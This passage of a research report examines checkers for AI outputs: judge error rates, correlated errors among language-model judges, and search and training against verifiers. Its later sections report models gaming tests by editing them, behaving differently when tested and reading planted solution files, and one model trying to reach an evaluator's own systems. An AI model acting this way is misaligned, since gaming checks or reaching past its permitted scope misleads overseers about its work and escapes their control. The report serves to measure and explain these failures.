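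A false-accept rate measured with one generator may greatly underestimate the rate for a stronger one, so users should measure it again after switching models. If the checker gives scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough to correct the problem. For 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19.

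### Tries that fail together

The formula for *N* tries applies to one task with a known *p*. Using a model's average success rate as *p* makes forecasts far too optimistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the problems in Iyengar's MATH sample 27% of the time on average. If every problem had *p* = 0.27, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

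Adding a second model helps less than one might expect because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them would have raised solution coverage by 5 percentage points if they had failed independently, but it raised coverage by only 1.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software agents, all 175 submitted systems had failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues.

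Someone with many tasks and a limited budget can at least avoid spending most of it on the hardest ones. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare two ways of dividing tries among tasks. The first keeps trying one task until it is solved before moving to the next, so one very hard task can use up the rest of the budget. The second gives every unsolved task one try per round. On SWE-bench Lite, the second method solved as many tasks as the first with 17 to 36 times fewer tries.

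They prove that taking turns is the best way to allocate independent tries when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. The result also holds for an imperfect checker if it is more likely to accept a correct candidate than a wrong one, meaning that its false-accept and false-reject rates add up to less than 1. The proof is based on the number of correct answers that the checker accepts, with no penalty for false accepts, so it doesn't settle when to stop.

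### Judges that make the same mistakes

When language models act as checkers, taking a majority vote among several of them can reduce false accepts. If nine judges each independently accept a particular wrong answer with probability 30%, a majority accepts it only 9.9% of the time. Real judges are often fooled by the same answers, so the actual reduction is often smaller.

Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six judges. A larger panel is more likely to accept such answers.

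Whether extra judges help overall depends on what they do to *t*/*f*. Let *T<sub>k</sub>* and *F<sub>k</sub>* be the true-accept and false-accept rates for a majority of *k* verdicts. The panel has a lower precision than a single judge exactly when

*F<sub>k</sub>*/*F*<sub>1</sub> > *T<sub>k</sub>*/*T*<sub>1</sub>,

that is, when voting increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

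In one of Iyengar's constructed examples, 40% of candidates are correct. A judge always accepts the same 90% of correct candidates and always rejects the other 10%, so voting leaves the true-accept rate at 90%. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are plausible, and a judge accepts each of these 75% of the time. It accepts each of the other wrong candidates 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and the precision is 56%. A very large panel accepts all the plausible wrong candidates and none of the other wrong ones, which raises the false-accept rate to 60% and lowers the precision to 50%.

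The measured effects were smaller. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised the false-accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the true-accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. These overall rates met the condition, as did 61% of the individual problems. But the share of problems the system answered correctly changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so the extra judges did little harm, though the money spent on them was wasted.

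Extra verdicts did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Taking nine verdicts instead of one cut the false-accept rate by a quarter and raised the true-accept rate by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 with 64. Consulting the same eight judges repeatedly was therefore worthwhile on one kind of task but not on another, and this difference would be hard to predict without labelled examples.

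Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

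where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

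Some of these shared errors could be reasonable readings of sentences that people also disagreed on. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how divided the 100 people were. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. Human disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between that figure and the actual result, or 14% with finer groups.

Choosing more varied judges may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A different kind of check, such as running a program instead of reading it, seems more likely to catch errors that a panel of language models misses.

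### Planning with a small labelled pilot

A user with a fixed budget has to decide how many candidates to draw, which models to draw them from, and how much of the budget to use for checking. Iyengar proposes running a pilot to decide. The user draws a few dozen candidates for each task in a sample, records the checker's verdicts, and labels each candidate as correct or wrong. The method, called SPLIT, estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how correlated the models' failures are, and how often the checker errs. It then uses the success formula to pick the plan with the highest predicted success.

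In the main tests, the pilot covered half of each benchmark's tasks, usually with 32 candidates per task, and Iyengar scored the chosen plan on the other half. In each setting, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every simple rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points somewhere:

- Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, in a test with a simulated checker. At the smallest budgets, the rule couldn't afford even one candidate from that model, while SPLIT drew three from a cheaper one.
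- Asking for only one verdict per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.
- Always asking for nine verdicts lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

A version of SPLIT that treated all errors as independent fell short of the best plan by 1.2 to 4.8 times as much as the standard version, which accounts for shared errors.

SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its predictions are off, because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change how the plans rank. On CodeContests, its largest prediction error for any plan was typically 3 to 9 points, but the plan it chose was only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best.

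A pilot is useful only if it resembles later use. When Iyengar used the oldest software agents as a small pilot to predict how many issues newer ones would solve, every forecasting method predicted far too few. SPLIT also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so a generator that keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer could make its results unreliable.

### What it costs to measure a checker

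Measuring *t* and *f* requires candidates whose correctness is known from a source other than the checker. The estimate of *t* is the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, and the estimate of *f* is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use these rates to correct the common mistake of reporting the share of answers a judge accepts as the share that are correct.

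Rearranging the formula for *s* gives the correction, *p* = (*s* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). Suppose a judge has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. If it accepts 60% of a model's answers, the estimate is that 50% are correct. If it accepts 30%, the estimate is zero, because this judge would accept 30% of answers even if every one were wrong.

In that last case, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples, half correct and half wrong, are enough to estimate *p* with a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

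Showing that a checker is accurate enough for hard tasks requires testing it on many wrong candidates. By the rule of three, if a checker rejects all of 200 wrong candidates, its false-accept rate *f* could still be as high as 1.5%. If only 1% of candidates are correct and the checker accepts all of them (*p* = 0.01, *t* = 1), its precision could then be as low as 40%. Precision of 90% requires *f* to be below 0.11%, and to show that, the checker would have to reject about 2,700 wrong candidates in a row.

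Measuring precision directly, by labelling a random sample of the candidates that the checker accepts, often takes less work than estimating *t* and *f*. With 200 labels and a precision near 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. But the result applies only to that generator and mix of tasks, whereas estimates of *t* and *f* can be reused with a new generator's *p* if the new generator makes similar mistakes.

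*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each judge added to a panel may bring information but also requires more labelled examples. Eight judges can return 256 patterns of "accept" and "reject", so 200 labelled examples can't cover them all.

Another approach is to measure how often the whole system returns a correct answer for each possible number of tries, without estimating the checker's error rates. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculated how many answers this takes for 100 multiple-choice questions and up to 64 tries. Drawing 64 answers per question, 6,400 in all, gives an estimate for every number of tries. But the estimates are noisy, so a user who picks the highest of the 64 will often pick one that is high only by chance. With a standard method, it takes 192,000 answers to guarantee with 95% confidence that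 all 64 estimates are within about 3 percentage points of the truth.

Most of that cost comes from differences between questions. The standard method draws questions at random, so its estimates vary with how many easy ones it draws. Sarkar and Baichoo instead put every question to the model twice in each round and used the differences between paired results to measure the remaining noise. This gave the same guarantee with 79,133 answers and cut the cost from $4.61 to $1.91.

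The checker was the model's own confidence, measured by the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. With 64 tries, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 73.6% to 96.0%, but choosing the most confident answer raised accuracy only to 76.7%. Majority voting reached 78.7%.

The audit was this cheap because the questions had an answer key and many answers were repeats, so a program had to grade only 256 different answers to produce all 6,160 labels. For essays or software repairs, where hardly any two candidates are the same, someone might have to judge nearly all 6,160, and the labels would probably cost far more than the answers. The guarantee also covers only those 100 questions. Extending it to new questions of the same kind would take a larger random sample of questions, because it would again have to account for the differences between questions.

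## Language models as checkers

No program can confirm that an essay is accurate or that a proof written in ordinary prose is valid, so the checker has to be a person or a language-model judge. Using a language model makes most sense if models judge answers better, or with less computation, than they produce them.

### What researchers mean by the gap

The difference between judging and producing answers is usually called the generation–verification gap, but papers measure it in different ways. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model answers each question 128 times, a judge scores the answers, and the researchers discard those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

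*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between solution coverage, which is the share of questions with at least one correct generated answer, and the share of questions for which the judge picks a correct answer.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly on a single try, and with many tries produces at least one correct answer to 90% of them. A judge choosing among those tries picks a correct answer to 60% of all the questions. Song and colleagues define the gap as the judge's improvement over a single try, which is 20 percentage points here. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as the judge's shortfall from the 90%, which is 30 points. A better judge would widen the gap under the first definition and narrow it under the second.

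*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares how often a model answers a question correctly with how often it correctly judges a proposed answer. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but almost never produces the correct score of a basketball game, so the raw comparison makes models look better at judging than they are. The paper therefore also reports how much more accurate a model's verdicts are than the best constant verdict, such as always saying "yes".

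### Difficulty, generator and judge

A single figure for the gap also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured false accepts and false rejects separately. They used 15 models as both generators and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, with known answers that the judges didn't see. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the average success rate across all the models measured the problem's difficulty.

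On harder problems, judges rejected more of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected followed no clear pattern. This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the problem is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

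A small model solved this problem correctly, but GPT-4o, the judge, counted only one of the two balls, got 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct one.

Comparing answers in this way can make a judge less accurate than random guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer. If it picks between the two wrong options at random, it also accepts half of the wrong answers, because they match its own. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong answers, is 25%. On some hard reasoning problems, the judges in the study scored below 50%.

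The generator's strength mattered most when the solution was wrong. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Iyengar similarly found that unit tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them.

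Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or stop without an answer, and a judge can detect these failures without solving the problem. For example, when asked about the sum of two random primes, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Strong models are more likely to miss a case early on and reason consistently from there. Nothing later in the solution contradicts the mistake, so even a strong judge may accept it.

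Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the relationship varied with the difficulty of the problems. On hard mathematics problems, average judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the strongest judges. A model that can solve a problem may still miss errors in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points.

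All these models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The main patterns also held for two models trained to reason at length and for one with 235 billion parameters, so they aren't limited to the smallest models.

### A case where judging was cheaper

Zhou and colleagues also compared the number of tokens GPT-4o used to solve 181 fairly easy mathematics problems with the number it used to judge a small model's solutions. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, and providers usually charge for them.

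| Arrangement | Correct | GPT-4o tokens per problem | Qwen3-4B tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 483 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, judged by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

GPT-4o used 60% fewer tokens judging Qwen3-4B's answers than solving the problems itself, for about the same accuracy. But the two models together used 744 tokens, more than GPT-4o used alone, so judging saves money only if a Qwen3-4B token costs less than about half as much as a GPT-4o token. It also worked because Qwen3-4B was already almost as accurate without the judge, which added only 1.6 percentage points.

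Judging helped weaker generators more. On the same problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points without a judge and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o judged both. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o didn't help much and was only slightly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

An answer that a program can check easily may still be hard for a language model to check. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and block of a four-by-four grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A finished grid can be checked by looking at twelve groups of four numbers. The largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% when it filtered its own answers, but the three smaller ones barely improved. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen mathematics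 being checked in their training data, but not Sudoku.

Training can teach a model to check answers to the puzzle without teaching it to solve the puzzle. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for implicit reward models. A reward model scores answers, and an implicit one bases the score on how much more probable training has made an answer. If the answer's probability was π<sub>0</sub> before training and is π now, the score is β ln(π/π<sub>0</sub>), where β is a fixed positive number.

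Training can make every correct answer outscore every wrong one by a margin δ just by making correct answers more probable, relative to wrong ones, by a factor of *e*<sup>δ/β</sup>. Suppose this factor is 10, and the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer before training. After training, it can rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but its chance of producing a correct answer may be no more than one in 100 million.

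Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point exactly once. Finding one is a classic hard problem, but checking one only requires following the route. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new graphs, the implicit reward model scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to generate routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

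Ranking a correct answer above a single wrong one is easier than picking a rare correct answer out of many wrong ones. If there were one correct route and 1,000 wrong ones, and each wrong route had a 0.7% chance of outscoring the correct one, about seven would rank above it. A short program would make no mistakes on this puzzle.

### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Answering a factual question involves no search for a solution, so there is less reason to expect judging an answer to be easier than producing one. Song and colleagues expected no gap between the two, reasoning that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it.

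Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between recognising and recalling facts when they controlled what the models had read. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences and regularly asked them both "What is the cure?" and "Is Hoibalbali the cure?", along with questions that proposed a wrong answer. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. With enough further training, the gap usually closed.

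Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between recall and recognition, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. But when the researchers changed an answer and trained the models on the new version, the models recalled the new answer but accepted both versions, so a judge with this fault would approve outdated answers.

Commercial models show a similar gap for facts that are not widely reported. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). It accepts both or neither the other 27% of the time.

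Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier result arose because the facts in Natural Questions are so common that models can recall them as reliably as they recognize them. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, since even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The explanation could still be true if the model could both recall and recognize some of the answers and do neither for the rest.

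The difference may also come from the source of the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model already rates its own wrong answers as likely, so it may have more trouble rejecting them. If so, a model could be useful for checking other people's claims but poor at checking its own.

### Giving better judges more weight

Combining several judges and giving the more accurate ones more weight can improve on a single judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver from 33 judges and reward models. It turns each score into "accept" or "reject", drops the least useful judges and estimates the accuracy of the rest. It then calculates how likely each answer is to be correct and returns the most likely one.

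The calculation uses the odds from the section on repeated sampling. An "accept" multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, and a "reject" multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose one good judge has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and two poor judges each have *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4. If the good judge accepts and both poor judges reject, the odds change by a factor of 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4. An answer that started with even odds is now 80% likely to be correct, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

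Weaver needs few labels because it estimates *t* and *f* from how often the judges agree. If judges 1 and 2 make independent errors, they both accept an answer with probability

*p* *t*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*) *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>.

The system looks for values of *t* and *f* that match the observed agreement between every pair of judges. It estimates *p*, the share of correct answers, from a labelled 1% of the data.

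Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks. The hardest benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Way of choosing an answer | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Ten top-ranked reward models, equal weights | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
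| Perfect judge | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so an answer counts as correct if it names the right option, even if the reasoning is wrong. Running all the judges also takes far more computation than writing the answers. A small model trained to imitate the combined score kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation by at least 97%.

The weak point is the assumption that judges' errors are independent. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and two judges always give the same verdict, accepting half of all answers regardless of whether they are correct. The formula can match their perfect agreement only by treating both as always right or both as always wrong. Comparing them with other judges would help to expose them, unless those judges shared their mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges helped less and less, which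 they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

### Proposing errors and validating them

A judge can also save experts work when it isn't reliable enough to make the final decision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses judges to decide which mathematical proofs an expert should read. Because valid proofs of hard problems are rare, the method is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of valid ones, for example 5%.

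The usual method is to have a model judge the whole proof several times and reject it if enough verdicts are negative. Extra verdicts soon stop helping, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same model's opinion. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, splits the work into two jobs:

1. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof. It then divides the proof in two, divides each half again, and looks for errors in every part with the full text still in view.
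2. A validator considers one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error.
3. The system takes the error that the validator most often called serious. If the share of "serious" verdicts reaches a threshold, it rejects the proof.

The idea is that an error is easier to confirm than to find, because confirming it means examining a single claim instead of searching the whole proof. The proposer can therefore raise many doubtful objections and leave the validator to discard the wrong ones.

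Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to simulate problems beyond a judge's ability. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. For the last column, the researchers also trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors.

| Problems | Repeated whole-proof verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
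| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts had 46% fewer invalid proofs to read with OSVerify than with repeated verdicts, and 57% fewer when OSVerify used the trained validator. On the research problems, OSVerify also did better at every token budget tested, so the gain didn't come simply from using more computation.

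To find one valid proof, an expert must read an average of 1/precision accepted proofs. This equals 1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/(*tp*), where *p* is the share of proofs that are valid, and *t* and *f* are the shares of valid and invalid proofs that the judge accepts. If *p* is 1% and *t* is 95%, then with the values of *f* for Putnam100, the expert reads about 65 proofs per valid one after repeated verdicts, 32 after OSVerify and 12 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

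These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they tested it on. On new problems, a threshold meant to reject 5% of valid proofs might reject more. The validator can also be consistently wrong. On Putnam100, the untrained version couldn't reject any invalid proofs without also rejecting a valid one.

In a separate trial with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Experts can examine a reported error directly, so a confirmed error is useful even if the judge is unreliable. When the judge accepts a proof, experts have nothing comparable to examine, and on the research problems in the table even the trained system accepted 38% of invalid proofs.

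### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

Even if a model judges answers better than it solves problems, users can't necessarily trust the answers it accepts. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then judges its own answers. It accepts all 60 correct ones and rejects 10 wrong ones that contain careless slips. It also accepts the other 30 wrong answers, because they come from misconceptions it still holds when it judges. The model has judged 70 answers correctly, but a third of the 90 it accepted are wrong.

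This model's verdicts are right 70% of the time, so it judges answers more accurately than it solves problems. But 30 of the 90 answers it accepts are wrong, including every answer it accepts on the questions affected by its misconceptions.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from judging their own solutions, and that judging helped less the more the judge's own solutions resembled those of the model being judged. A judge from a different model family was often more useful. The results also suggest that stronger models are less effective at judging their own work but more effective at judging work from other families.

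Using a checker from a different model family doesn't remove every shared mistake. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, on historical stock-market data. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

As with unit tests, a judge that catches one generator's mistakes may miss another's. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge Qwen2.5-72B missed a far larger share of Qwen3-32B's mistakes than of Llama-3.1-8B's. Qwen3-32B was the stronger generator and came from the judge's own family. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, its approval would raise the chance that a solution was correct from 50% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 55% for Qwen3-32B.

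## Searching and training against a checker

Besides filtering answers, many AI systems use a checker's verdicts to influence what the generator proposes next, either by choosing which candidates to build on or by training the generator. This can lead to answers that independent tries would almost never reach. It also makes the checker's mistakes more dangerous, because the system builds on any wrong answer that passes.

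### Evolutionary program search

An evolutionary search over programs repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes a program, usually by changing an earlier one.
2. The checker runs the program and gives it a score.
3. The system keeps the programs that are valid and score well.
4. It puts some of these in the next prompt and asks the model for a variation.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was one of the first systems to do this. According to *GoalEvolve* (2026), a person supplies a fixed program and the model rewrites one function inside it. FunSearch keeps its programs in several separate populations and favours high-scoring ones when it writes the next prompt. One of its targets was a rule for packing items into bins.

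AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It edits code directly and can use scores from several checkers at once. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes its main advance as moving from short functions to whole codebases, and credits it with improvements on long-standing problems, including matrix multiplication.

By 2026, this kind of search could be simple and cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best circle packings found to date, for $28. The system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per round and keeps only the best program so far.

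Circle packing suits this method because a separate program can check each result. It only has to confirm that every circle lies inside the container and that the centres of any two circles are at least as far apart as their radii combined. If the checker allows tiny overlaps because of rounding, the search will tend to use up the whole allowance, since larger circles score better.

Many scores are less exact. If the checker runs each program on only a few random inputs, a program's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck. If quality and luck follow the same bell curve, then on average half of the top-scoring program's lead over a typical program is luck. Trying more programs increases the lead, but on average half of it is still luck.

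### Acceptance as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that earned a reward. For coding models, the reward usually comes from passing a set of tests. Gui (2026) notes in *Coding or Cheating?* that this method scales well because it needs no human judgement.

A search that finds a weakness in the checker affects the results on one task, but training that rewards exploiting the weakness changes the model, which may then use the same trick on other tasks, including ones nobody checks.

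### How steering raises the error rate

Some tasks have no correct answer, such as proving a false conjecture, so any answer the checker accepts is a false accept. If a checker accepts one in 10,000 wrong candidates, 10,000 independent tries at such a task have a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>) of producing at least one false accept. With 100,000 tries, the chance is over 99.99%.

This calculation assumes that the false-accept rate stays the same, but a search can raise it. Suppose a checker uses ten fixed tests, each with ten possible answers. A useless program that stores a random answer for each test would pass all ten once in 10 billion tries, on average.

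Suppose the checker also reports how many tests the program passed. A search can change one stored answer at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. After at most 90 changes, the program passes every test, though it still can't solve anything else. This can happen without access to the tests or any intent to cheat.

Training can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard type of task succeed 1% of the time. In one attempt out of 1,000, the model instead uses a shortcut that never gives a correct answer but passes the checker 50% of the time. In the simplest kind of training, the model learns after each round to imitate its accepted attempts. The shortcut passes 50 times as often as an honest attempt, so each round multiplies the odds that the model uses it by 50.

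| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 29% |
| 2 | 71% | 36% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 0.02% |

Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 1% to 50% and might conclude that the model had learned to solve the task. Measuring the checker's precision before training would not have revealed the problem either, because it was 95% then.

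Real training moves in smaller steps, but it still makes a shortcut more common whenever the shortcut passes more often than honest work. On an easy task, where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and the shortcut passes less often, the same training would make the shortcut rarer. A model is therefore most likely to learn to exploit its checker on hard or impossible tasks.

### Tests that contradict the specification

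Exploitation is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a program that exploits the tests passes them just as a correct one does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in two sets of coding tasks so that they contradict the specification, which means a program can pass only by violating the specification.

One task is to count the whole numbers in a range that have as many even digits as odd ones and are divisible by a given number. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3. In other tasks, the researchers kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it.

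The models were told to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to change the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the software repairs made impossible by altering one expected answer in the tests, and 54% of those made impossible by contradictory tests. On short programming-contest problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one.

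These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, and all four exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

### Test-gaming by newer models

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark measures a different kind of exploitation. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, as if someone had left it there by accident. Monitoring software recorded whether the model opened these files, so no person or language model had to judge its behaviour.

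| Model | No warning | General warning against exploits | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, since a developer can ask a model not to cheat but can't list weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not help with Gemini.

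The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, so opening them was not always a clear violation. In one run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. On the other hand, the monitoring software would have missed any exploit that didn't involve the folder.

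How often a model exploits its checker depends on the benchmark. The four models that Roth and colleagues also ran on ImpossibleBench exploited at most 2% of the tasks in a third benchmark, EvilGenie. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but exploited the fewest tests on ImpossibleBench.

Difficulty matters in several of the studies. Roth and colleagues found more exploitation on harder tasks. Gui removed any leaked answers from 20 software tasks and blocked network access, and nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. (Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, showed no clear attempt.)

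*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat, which suggests that the details of training affect cheating more than capability does.

In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

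When a model exploits its checker, its measured ability can become almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts to cheat counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

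OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard cybersecurity tasks with a shortcut planted outside the permitted target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra solved the task in only 1.3% of runs, so it usually failed without cheating. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two kinds of planted shortcut and doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

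### Learning to side with the grader

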